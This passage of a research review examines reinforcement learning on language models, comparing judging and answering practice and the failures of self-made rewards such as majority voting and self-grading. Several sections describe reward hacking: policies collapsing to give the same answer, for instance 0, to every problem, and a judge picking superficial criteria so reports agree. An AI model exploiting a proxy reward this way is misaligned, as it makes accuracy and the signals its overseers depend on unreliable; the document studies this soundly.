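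The judge training also biased the model towards high scores. When the model compared two of its own judgements, it initially chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time, but after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. The average score it gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. Training on self-made rewards can also end in collapse, which is discussed under the fifth view.

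### Training a model only to judge

A cleaner test of the fourth view uses a reward from outside the model. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model only to pick the better of two answers, then measured how well it answered questions itself. They started from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a vision–language model, which takes images as well as text.

Each of the 40,000 training items had an image, a question, two answers by other models, and a label from a person or a GPT model that named the better answer or declared a tie. The original dataset also included GPT's reasons for each label. Wang and colleagues removed them so that the model would have to find its own. They trained with GRPO on this reward:

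reward = 0.9 × (1 if the verdict matches the label) + 0.1 × (1 if the output follows the format)

The format requires the model to reason between two markers and then put its verdict in a box. In this format, a right verdict receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0.1. Once the model always follows the format, every output receives at least 0.1, so only the correctness of its verdicts affects learning.

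Judging improved from 61.3 to 68.1 on average across two benchmarks. Answering also improved, although no reward had depended on the model's own answer to a question. On the 22 answering benchmarks, the starting model averages 53.7 when told to think first, and the trained model averages 56.4. The headline gain of 5.7% is a relative increase, from 54.28 to 57.38, in an average that also includes the two judging benchmarks.

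The 2.7-point gain is modest but probably not specific to one model. The same training raised the answering average by about 1 point in two versions of MiMo-VL, a stronger vision–language model, and by 1.2 points in an 11-billion-parameter Llama model.

Part of the gain could come from learning to think before answering rather than from learning to judge. To check this, Wang and colleagues trained another copy on the same items with only the format reward.

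| | Starting model | Starting model, told to think first | Trained on format only | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Image reasoning | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| Charts | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Video reasoning | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| Judging | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 |

Thinking first accounts for about half of the improvement in image and video reasoning. It slightly lowered scores on general questions and charts, so it explains none of the improvement there. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest of the improvement to better perception, since a model has to process an image in detail to detect that one of two answers describes something that isn't there.

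That is plausible, but the control only rules out format as the full explanation. It does not separate perception from anything else the preference reward might teach. A run with shuffled labels would show whether the verdicts had to be right. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment on text mathematics, random rewards gave almost no improvement, which suggests that the verdicts do have to be right.

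The training method also mattered. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model to imitate GPT's written verdicts on the 40,000 pairs, its judging score rose by less than a point and its overall average fell from 54.3 to 53.6. Yuan and colleagues had also taught judging by imitation, which had not improved answering either. The carry-over therefore seems to depend on the reasoning that a model practises for itself under reinforcement learning, not just on exposure to judging examples.

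### The peak near step 350

Wang and colleagues plot both abilities over the 400 steps of the judging run. The two rise together until about step 200. After that the link is weaker, as judging fluctuates while answering peaks around step 350 and then begins to fall.

The early part of this plot is weaker evidence for a single ability than it looks, because any two skills that improve during the same training run will correlate over time, even if each improves for its own reason. Thinking first is one reason each could improve, since it slightly raised the scores for both image reasoning and judging in the format-only control.

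Wang and colleagues suggest that the late decline comes from overfitting, in which the model still does well on judging benchmarks but gives feedback that no longer suits general tasks. The feedback part of this explanation does not fit their set-up, because every reward came from a fixed label and the model never graded its own answers during training. If its judging had got worse, it would have earned less reward, but its bad verdicts would not have been used to train its answers.

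The model may still have overfitted in the ordinary sense. It could have learned peculiarities of the 40,000 pairs, including the tastes of the people and GPT models that labelled them, and these could have affected how it wrote. The two tasks may also interfere with each other, so that weight changes that help with judging eventually impair the model's ability to answer.

Held-out preference pairs from the same dataset could help separate these explanations. If accuracy on them fell near step 350, overfitting would be the more likely cause. If it held steady while answering performance declined, interference would be more likely. The judging benchmarks fluctuated but did not collapse, which fits interference slightly better, though their questions differ from the training pairs.

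The fall may also be noise. It covers only about the last 50 steps, and Wang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds.

### Which skill to train first

Wang and colleagues then combined the 40,000 judging items with 70,000 ordinary problems that have known answers.

| Training | Judging | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| Judging only | 68.1 | 56.41 |
| Answering only | 57.2 | 56.72 |
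| Both, mixed together | 64.9 | 55.53 |
| Judging, then answering | 62.9 | 56.53 |
| Answering, then judging | 64.9 | 57.54 |

The run that mixed judging and answering data had the worst answering score of the five, and it judged worse than the model trained on judging alone. If judging and answering were one ability, mixing the data should have worked at least as well as using either kind alone. Answering practice after judging training also lowered the judging score by 5.2 points, and it raised the answering score by only 0.1 points.

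Judging practice after answering practice worked better. It raised the answering score by 0.8 points and recovered 7.7 points in judging. Judging practice therefore seems to help answering more than answering practice helps judging. But the differences in answering are all about two points or less, and the two-stage runs had more training in total than the runs on one kind of data.

Three other published models that started from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B and trained on answering also judged worse than that base model, with averages of 59.8, 53.9 and 32.3. The last scored 29.3 on a benchmark that involves choosing the better of two answers, where guessing would score about 50. It probably failed to give usable verdicts or declared too many ties, so its low score may reflect a decline in instruction following more than in judgement.

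Better judging was still useful in practice. Wang and colleagues had their models write 128 answers to each question on five benchmarks and pick one through a knockout of pairwise comparisons. This raised the average score of the model trained only to judge from 54.9 with a single answer to 64.0. With the untrained model as the judge, the same answers gave 59.4, and a majority vote gave 58.3. The model trained on answering and then judging started higher, at 57.2, but reached only 63.5 because it judged less well. Picking a correct answer whenever one existed among the 128 would have given 93.9, so even the best judge missed most of the possible gain.

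### Turning a policy's own answers into judging exercises

SPARK, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains both skills at once without preference labels. Ordinary training with a verifiable reward discards the policy's answers after each update. SPARK reuses them, in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a question whose correct answer is known.
2. A rule-based checker gives each answer 1 or 0, and GRPO turns these scores into advantages.
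3. The trainer turns the same answers into three kinds of exercise. The model must say whether one answer is right, choose the better of two answers, or check an answer and correct it if it is wrong.
4. The model trains on these exercises too. The checker's earlier marks supply the labels, and the usual KL penalty applies.

A group of four answers, one of them correct, could supply four exercises of the first kind, three pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and three wrong answers to correct. Because the policy wrote these answers, the judging exercises change as its mistakes change.

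The checker's marks train the answers throughout, and the model's own verdicts never enter the reward. The objective therefore does not contain the loop that Liu and colleagues describe, in which better judging gives better training signals, which lead to better answers and then to better judging. If judging practice helps answering, it must do so through the weights that the two tasks share.

They compared SPARK with simpler GRPO runs, using a vision–language model and a text model of 7 billion parameters each.

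| Training | Vision model, mathematics | Vision model, judging | Text model, mathematics | Text model, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 | 51.2 | 45.3 |
| Answering only | 55.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 |
| Both | 56.5 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 | 56.6 | 57.3 |

The vision results match what the fourth view predicts. Training on judging alone produced three-quarters of the mathematics gain that training on answering did, and training on both worked better than training on either alone.

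The text results fit this view much less well. Judging practice alone made the text model a worse judge, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. It also barely changed the mathematics average. That average covers six tests, including two AIME competitions, and solving one more AIME problem raises it by about 0.6 points, so the first three mathematics scores in that column are indistinguishable. In a 32-billion-parameter vision model, the simpler run on both kinds of data raised the mathematics score from 57.2 to 63.4 but lowered the judging score from 58.0 to 55.9.

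Full SPARK did much better than the simpler run on both kinds of data, especially in the text model's judging. Unlike that run, it draws its judging exercises from the current policy and adds the correction exercises, but the ablation does not separate the effects of these two changes. In a smaller ablation, the vision model scored 56.9 in mathematics with exercises built from final answers alone, 56.9 with exercises built from full reasoning, and 58.8 with both.

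The comparison may also overstate SPARK's advantage, because its scores appear to include self-checking, in which the model judges its answer after writing it and tries again if it judges the answer wrong. Self-checking raised the answering-only vision model from 55.2 to 56.6, so SPARK's advantage over that model may be 2.2 points instead of 3.6. It lowered the untrained vision model's average from 49.1 to 39.9, because that model often misjudged its answers. A model can therefore solve problems fairly well and still be too poor a judge to benefit from checking its own work.

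### Why answering practice raised judging in one paper and lowered it in the other

Answering practice lowered the judging average from 61.3 to 57.2 in the LLaVA-Critic-R1 experiments but raised the average from 42.0 to 50.0 in the SPARK experiments. Both sets of experiments started from the same 7-billion-parameter vision–language model.

Much of the difference comes from what each average includes.

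| Paper | Judging test | Before | After answering practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | VL-RewardBench | 50.7 | 47.3 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | MM-RLHF | 71.8 | 67.0 |
| SPARK | RewardBench 2 | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| SPARK | RewardBench 2, mathematics part | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| SPARK | VL-RewardBench | 47.7 | 51.5 |
| SPARK | VL-RewardBench, mathematics part | 35.5 | 62.1 |

The SPARK average counts the mathematics parts twice, once within the full benchmarks and once on their own. The mathematics part of VL-RewardBench accounts for more than four-fifths of the total gain. The average over the two full benchmarks rises by only about 2 points. Training the model to solve mathematics problems made it much better at judging answers to such problems but changed its other judging very little.

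The papers still report opposite changes in the overall VL-RewardBench score, which fell by 3.4 points in one and rose by 3.8 in the other. The training problems in the LLaVA-Critic-R1 paper included natural images and charts as well as mathematics, while the judging exercises that SPARK built from its problems were all mathematical. The prompts also differed. Liu and colleagues used the benchmark's own detailed instructions, while Wang and colleagues used their thinking format.

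Differences in measurement alone could explain a good part of this disagreement. Both teams also tested MM-Eureka-7B, a public model, on VL-RewardBench. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 53.8 and Liu and colleagues reported 48.8, a gap of 5 points.

Training a model to answer has no dependable effect on its judging, and can raise or lower judging accuracy even within one paper. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe to train text models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics answers. The models' accuracy at judging another model's solutions changed by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points respectively.

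### Judging a problem usually means solving it

Training a model to judge has a more consistent effect on its answering than the reverse. Chen and colleagues also trained each of their three models only to judge. At each step, the model wrote answers to mathematics problems and a checker marked them. They dropped problems on which every answer was wrong and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that a model could not succeed by always giving the same verdict. The model then earned a reward only for judging these answers correctly.

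| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy after answering practice | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Mathematics accuracy after judging practice | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Change in judging after answering practice | +0.4 | −4.6 | +4.4 |
| Change in judging after judging practice | +16.7 | +5.9 | +5.0 |

After 1,000 steps, models trained to judge answers were about as accurate at mathematics as models trained to answer. Their solutions were also much shorter, averaging 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458 for the largest model.

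The two kinds of practice match less closely on individual benchmarks. The largest model scored 18.1% on AIME 2025 after answering practice and 11.7% after judging practice, but on AIME 2024 it scored higher after judging practice (19.4%, against 16.3%). Equal numbers of steps also do not mean equal compute, because in judging practice the model has to write the answers before it can judge them.

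A likely reason for the carry-over is that a model with no answer key usually has to solve a problem to judge an answer to it. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models to choose between two answers to each problem, and the better solvers were on average the better judges. When the prompt included the correct answer, all the models chose correctly about 95% of the time, so most of their errors had come from not knowing the solution.

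On this account, judging practice is partly answering practice with a less direct reward. A model that solves the problem correctly when judging will usually earn the reward, so training reinforces solving it. Answering practice does not require the model to examine someone else's answer, which would explain why it helps judging less reliably. The account also fits the SPARK results, where answering practice in mathematics mostly improved judging in mathematics.

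A model that can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it. Sun and colleagues found that models asked to compare answers misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve on their own. Guessing would misjudge half.

They make the judge write its own solution first. A correct solution earns 0.5, and the verdict earns another 0.5. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy across four judging benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 72.7%. The share of solvable problems that it misjudged fell by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when only the verdict earned a reward. If judging and answering were a single ability, the model should not have needed a separate reward for connecting them.

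Practice at correcting answers also seems to improve a model's first attempts. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that after a model was trained to revise its answers in response to a verifier's comments, its accuracy before seeing any comments rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on a somewhat easier set.

### Equations for the gap between solving and checking

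Theoretical work starts from a difference between judging and answering. *Mind the Gap* (2024) studies the generation–verification gap, roughly how much better a model's answers become when the model filters them by its own checks. If the gap is positive, the model can improve by training on the answers it keeps. For small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method of checking, even though the models could solve some problems. With some checking methods, the gap relative to the model's room for improvement grew steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining.

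The gap also depends on the subject. For factual knowledge, *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the gap appears only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. The paper also cites earlier work in which models generated better than they verified, so verifying is not always easier.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn the idea into equations for a whole training run. Let S be the solver's uncertainty and V the verifier's, where lower values mean greater ability, and let G = S − V be the gap between them. The gap drives both abilities:

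dS/dt = −α(kG − b)

dV/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, with α larger than β, while k and b describe how strongly the gap drives them. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b). The gap therefore shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and S and V level off along with it.

In this example, α = 2, β = 1, k = 1 and b = 0, and the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.6.

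| Time | Solver uncertainty | Verifier uncertainty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves of this kind to ten epochs of self-improvement in small language models. For Phi-4-mini on two mathematics datasets, the curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1% for the harder dataset and from 73.4% to 88.5% for the easier one.

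The good fit supports the theory less than it seems to. Uncertainty here is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own answers, so a model that comes to assign high probability to wrong answers counts as more able. The verifier's figure is computed from answers that pass the model's own check and have the highest model probability for their length. This selection alone tends to make the verifier look better than the solver. Many processes that level off follow an exponential curve, so the fit does not show that the gap causes the improvement.

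The equations also predict that a solver that starts out worse will end up better, because the wider gap drives both abilities further before it closes. If the solver in the example starts at 1.1 instead of 1.0, with the same verifier, both abilities end at 0.1 instead of 0.2. Sun and colleagues derive this relationship and treat it as support for the idea that the gap drives improvement, but it would be surprising if making a model worse at solving reliably improved the final result.

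Sun and colleagues assume that judging and answering both improve throughout training, which is the main limitation of their work for the question of whether the two stay together. Their equations can describe an early joint rise and a plateau, but not a peak followed by a fall. To describe a run like LLaVA-Critic-R1's, the equations would need another term that allows answering to get worse while judging holds steady.

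## Fifth view: a signal taken from the policy repeats the policy's mistakes

A trainer can take the reward from the policy itself by counting which answer it gives most often, measuring how confident it is, or having it grade its own work. These methods need no answer key, so they could in principle work on problems that nobody has solved. But on the fifth view, such a reward only measures whether the policy agrees with itself. If a policy misreads a problem the same way nine times out of ten, training on that agreement makes the misreading more common. The proxy reward can then rise while accuracy falls.

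Several long training runs have ended this way. But in short runs, training a policy on its own votes can work almost as well as training it with an answer key, and the fifth view does not obviously explain why.

### Majority vote on two prompts

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) use the most common reward of this kind. The policy writes a group of answers to a problem, and the trainer extracts the final result from each. The most frequent result becomes the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The trainer then updates the policy as it would with an answer key.

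Suppose the policy writes ten answers to each of two problems. The first asks for the speed of a train that covers 120 km in 1.5 hours. Five answers give 80 km/h, which is right, three give 180 and two give 90. GRPO gives the five right answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The second problem asks for the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Five answers give 10 cents, three give 5 cents, which is right, and two give 55 cents. The five answers of 10 cents get +1, and the rest, including the three right ones, get −1.

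The table shows what happens if the updates continue. It uses a step size of 3 and the simple policy from the third view, which stores one number for each answer. It assumes that the policy's most probable answer always wins the vote.

| Updates | Average reward, either problem | Accuracy, train problem | Accuracy, ball problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
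| 1 | 0.76 | 76% | 14% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 88% | 7% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 95% | 2% | 49% |
| Limit | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The reward is the same for both problems at every step, so it doesn't show that training is going wrong on one of them. Average accuracy still rises towards the share of problems for which the policy's most likely answer was initially correct. This is an example of sharpening, in which training makes a policy's most likely answers even more likely.

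Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the general result that if the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for all others, gradient ascent drives the probability of the initially most likely answer to 1. If that answer is wrong, the policy still earns full reward for it.

The proposition treats one prompt in isolation and assumes that the vote picks the policy's most likely answer. In a small group of samples, the second most likely answer sometimes wins, and if two answers are nearly level, chance may decide which one comes to dominate. A KL penalty also keeps the probability below 100%. If the most likely answer starts at 50%, its optimal probability is 88% with a penalty coefficient of 0.5, but indistinguishable from 100% with the 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used.

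The proposition also implies less damage than the fifth view does. A policy that followed it exactly would end up as accurate as its initial majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single answer, so a fall below the starting accuracy needs another explanation.

### From better answers to one answer for everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, using RLOO with 16 problems per step and 32 answers to each. They measured accuracy on three other sets of competition problems. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy. When the training problems came from the MATH dataset or past AIME competitions, its peak accuracy matched that of training on the answer key.

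On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with the answer key. It peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then collapsed, while the run with the answer key kept improving. The policy's self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped just as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the policy wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data ended in a similar collapse.

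This failure differs from the one in the proposition. The policy learned to give the same answer to every problem, rather than settling on the answer it initially favoured for each one. The reward depends only on agreement, so always giving the same answer earns the maximum, and that may be easier to learn than solving hard problems.

The outcome was milder in a smaller experiment, in which Shafayat and colleagues trained the model by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested it on the same problems. For nearly every problem, the model came to give the same answer each time, and accuracy levelled off without collapsing. They suggest that with so few problems the votes soon become unanimous and learning stops, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying new problems on which the model can earn reward through a shortcut.

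Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse on DAPO. The first was stopping early. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so a labelled sample of 1% of the training problems was enough to tell when to stop. The second was taking all the labels from the starting model's votes instead of updating them during training, which kept the run stable at a similar level of accuracy. The third was training only on the easiest third of the problems. This avoided collapse for three passes through the data, even when the problems were chosen by the size of the majority vote instead of with an answer key.

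Zhang and colleagues try to make the reward harder to exploit by examining the reasoning as well as the final answer. At each step of a solution, they check which candidate answer the policy gives the highest probability. In correct solutions to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the eventual answer was already the most likely one at 82% of the steps on average, compared with 24% in incorrect solutions. A reward based on this pattern stayed accurate for longer in training than majority vote. But it comes from the policy's own probabilities, so a policy that is confident in a wrong method from the first step would earn a high reward. The gain in final accuracy was small. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% with this reward, 67.8% with majority vote and 67.4% when GRPO used the answer key.

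### Which models can learn from their own votes

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on an unusually large amount of mathematics before reinforcement learning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether majority voting also works for other models. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph problems.

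When the reward was majority vote, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model improved and kept its gains, on both mathematics and science. Rewarding the policy's confidence in its own next words failed in every setting, and even the specialised model collapsed after about 200 steps on mathematics.

The clearest failure was a general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. It improved, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to every question. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water for a given concentration, it worked out the correct mass of 68.4 g and then gave 0 as its final answer. In another problem, it derived the correct formula for a wheel's top speed and again answered 0. All the answers in the group matched, so each received the full reward. In at least these two cases, the model could still solve the problem but had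 been trained to answer 0 instead.

Rahman and colleagues also tested wrong labels separately from voting. They replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer for a chosen share of the prompts. These labels were fixed, so the policy could not change them during training. Up to 30% wrong labels did little harm in most settings. The Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, but the Llama models got worse when 50% or more of the labels were wrong, as did Qwen on graph problems. On mathematics, the Llama model's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests that the model was memorising answers.

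They trace the difference to the models' reasoning before and during training. A language model acting as judge rated whether each solution's reasoning supported its final answer, and the Llama model scored much lower than the Qwen models on mathematics. The Llama model also reached its maximum training reward sooner. When they trained on eight problems, it took 55 steps, compared with 302 for the specialised Qwen model.

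An intervention supports this explanation. Rahman and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. The model then improved under majority vote, but it did not when the fine-tuning used only final solutions. Better-supported reasoning may explain only part of the improvement, since fine-tuning on full reasoning also taught the model to write much longer solutions.

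### The reply that wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the argument from single prompts overlooks the fact that all problems share the same parameters. Each update combines the changes that a whole batch of problems calls for. They calculate that, with 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's answers to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem. The effect of wrong labels depends on whether those in a batch push the parameters in the same direction.

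Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × answer-key update + sideways part

The number β measures how much of the correct update is missing. If it is positive, learning is slower, as if the learning rate were lower. Only the sideways part changes the direction of learning. Its length R, relative to the answer-key update, follows from

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

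B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority. s_e is the typical size of one problem's sideways error, and s_g is the typical size of its correct gradient, which is the change in parameters that using the answer key would give. One ρ measures how closely the errors point the same way across problems, and the other measures the same for the correct gradients. A value of 0 means no shared direction.

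The formula follows from how vectors add. A hundred vectors of length 1 that all point the same way add up to a length of 100, but a hundred in unrelated directions add up to only about 10. Correct gradients partly share a direction because many problems require the same improvements in reasoning. If the errors don't share a direction, the correct part of the sum grows faster than the errors as the batch gets larger.

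For example, suppose 30% of the majorities are wrong, s_e equals s_g and ρ_g is 0.02.

| Problems in the batch | R if errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | R if errors are as aligned as correct gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.30 |

With unrelated errors, a large enough batch makes the sideways part negligible whatever the error rate. With shared errors, no batch size removes it.

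### Testing whether the errors share a direction

Wilson and colleagues compared the average majority-vote update with the average answer-key update in five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Much of each gradient is specific to its problem, so even two answer-key updates computed from different problems are not parallel. The researchers corrected for this sampling noise when estimating the cosine between the two averages, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The estimate was between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models, with values above 1 due to sampling error. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the majority vote's errors had about as little shared direction as purely random rewards would produce.

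Their most direct test compared two ways of reversing the same share of correct labels. One reversed labels at random. The other marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, so its errors followed one rule across all problems.

| Share of labels reversed | Cosine, random reversals | Cosine, reversals by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
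| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 30% of labels are reversed according to length, the update points slightly away from the correct direction. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward will mislead the policy. In the same experiment, an off-the-shelf reward model had a cosine of 0.982 with the correct direction. The shortfall is small, but a larger batch would not average it out as it would random error.

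Wilson and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once with majority votes and once with the answer key. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many changes as resampling alone would produce. The model did not train on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others. The proposition of Zhang and colleagues does not account for this improvement, because it treats each prompt separately.

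### How far the reply goes

Although the updates matched well, the resulting policies were not equally good. On MATH-500, 20 steps of majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from training with the answer key. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 with the answer key. Most of the policy's gain from its own votes therefore came from giving the answer it already favoured more often, as the fifth view would predict.

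Small errors may also add up. Across nine steps, the errors of different updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for the answer-key updates. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that nearly correct updates at each step do not guarantee the same final policy.

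The main comparison also leaves out problems that the policy always or never answered correctly, because the answer key provides no learning signal there. This left 164 of the 256 problems in one batch. When every answer is wrong, majority vote still rewards one of them, so if the fifth view is right, harm should be greatest on these problems. Including all 256 problems kept the corrected cosine near 1 (0.985) but raised the sideways part from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the answer-key update. The errors would still cancel in a large enough batch, but many did not cancel with 256 problems.

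Batch size may help to reconcile the reply with the collapses. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the shared part of the correct gradient begins to dominate at a batch size of about 37 to 50 problems. Shafayat and colleagues used 16, too few for much cancellation. For the two Llama models, the published cosines imply a threshold of roughly 130 to 210 problems. Rahman and colleagues used batches of 64, which might partly explain why Llama performed worse with wrong labels. But the general Qwen model that answered 0 to everything was also trained with batches of 64, so small batches are unlikely to explain every collapse.

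Length of training is the more serious gap. The runs by Wilson and colleagues lasted 26 steps, and the policy's outputs became much more random after step 15, a change they do not analyse. The two collapses came after at least 400 steps. In between, a policy could start to favour the same answer on many different problems. By Wilson and colleagues' own criterion, the wrong votes would then all reward the same behaviour, and a larger batch would no longer cancel them. The reply therefore explains the early success of majority voting well, but does not show that initially unrelated errors will stay unrelated.

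### Judges rewarded for consistency

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare. Research reports have no such answers, so *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement less directly. In its method, SCORE, one model both writes reports and judges them. The model searches for evidence and writes eight reports per question. When judging, it chooses the criteria for a report and their weights, and its scores on those criteria provide the reward for writing.

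The judge earns its own reward when the eight reports reach similar conclusions. SCORE measures similarity by the words the conclusions share, giving more weight to rare words. Eight reports that repeat the same mistake in similar words would therefore earn the judge a higher reward than eight sound reports that emphasise different evidence. Zhu and colleagues describe consistency as a sign of stability, not correctness, but the judge's own reward measures only consistency.

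Four things outside this loop limit what the model can do:

- Both roles can consult retrieved documents.
- Every five steps, GPT-5.2, which is not itself trained, revises which criteria the judge may choose from and how it must check evidence.
- A filter sets the writer's reward to zero if the judge has not searched enough before scoring.
- A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

These measures restrict how the judge works, but none of them checks its verdict against a known correct one. SPARK, which also uses one model for both roles, trains its judge on marks from an answer key. The retrieved documents are the closest thing to independent evidence in SCORE, and they help only if the judge reads them correctly.

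When Zhu and colleagues stopped updating the writer and trained only the judge, the share of valid citations in the reports fell sharply. They conclude that the judge had learned to choose superficial criteria that produced uniform reports, and to avoid requiring citations, which vary more. Training also collapsed when they used ten reports per question instead of eight, and it collapsed sooner with larger training sets. They recommend careful tuning and strict early stopping.

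Over 50 to 120 training steps, the full method raised the overall DeepResearchBench score by 2.5 to 5.0 points out of 100 across two models and two report-writing systems. In one system, the share of valid citations from a Qwen model rose from 36% to 66%. But DPO did nearly as well on the overall score in three of the four comparisons. GPT-5.2 also shaped the criteria during training and judges the benchmark, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences.

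### Shared weights, shared labels and policy-made labels

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) classify rewards by their source and by the outside evidence behind them. They warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. A judge and a policy can share a source of error in three ways, and each needs a different check.

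| What they share | Example | Error that can stay hidden | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One model both answers and judges | A misunderstanding that affects both solving and checking | An answer key, or a judge built on a different model |
| Labels | Two models learn from the same annotators or answer key | A bias or mistake in those labels | New labels from an independent source |
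| Labels made by the policy | The policy's majority answer sets the reward | Any wrong answer the policy favours | Any reliable label from outside the policy |

Shared weights do the least harm when the reward comes from outside the model, as in SPARK, where an answer based on a misunderstanding is rewarded only if the answer-key checker also makes a mistake. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the model's own scores guide its training, so training can reinforce the same misunderstanding.

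Giving reward models separate weights does not protect them from biases common to their training labels. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, but both could still have learned the crowdworkers' biases.

Labels that the policy makes during training are the most dangerous because the policy can change them. If it learns to answer 0 to everything, the labels also become 0, whereas the errors in an answer key stay the same throughout a run. This is probably why training stayed stable when Shafayat and colleagues used fixed labels from the starting model. A policy that answered 0 to everything would match few of those labels, even though they contain all of the starting model's mistakes.

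However, fixed labels may slow learning while preventing the policy from changing its own target. When Wilson and colleagues used the starting model's votes to label answers from step 20 of their run, the labels were almost as accurate as current votes (33% of majorities were right, compared with 35%). But the resulting update contained only 63% of the answer-key update, compared with 98% for current votes.

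## What the early rise in both scores consists of

Supporters of all five views accept that the proxy reward and the task score often rise together at the start of a run, but they disagree about why. Supporters of the first view think both scores rise because the reward model is still a good guide at that stage, while those of the fourth think judging and answering draw on a shared ability. Those of the fifth attribute much of the rise to sharpening, in which the policy gives more probability to answers it already favoured. Formatting may also contribute, because a policy that learns to put its answer where the checker looks for it scores higher without solving any more problems.

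Early gains from formatting and sharpening run out once the policy consistently uses one format and gives the same answer to a given prompt, whereas new ability could keep growing.

### Two rising curves correlate whatever the cause

Suppose a researcher saves a policy at seven points in a training run and, for each saved copy, records how many of its answers the judge accepts and how many are right. The figures are invented.

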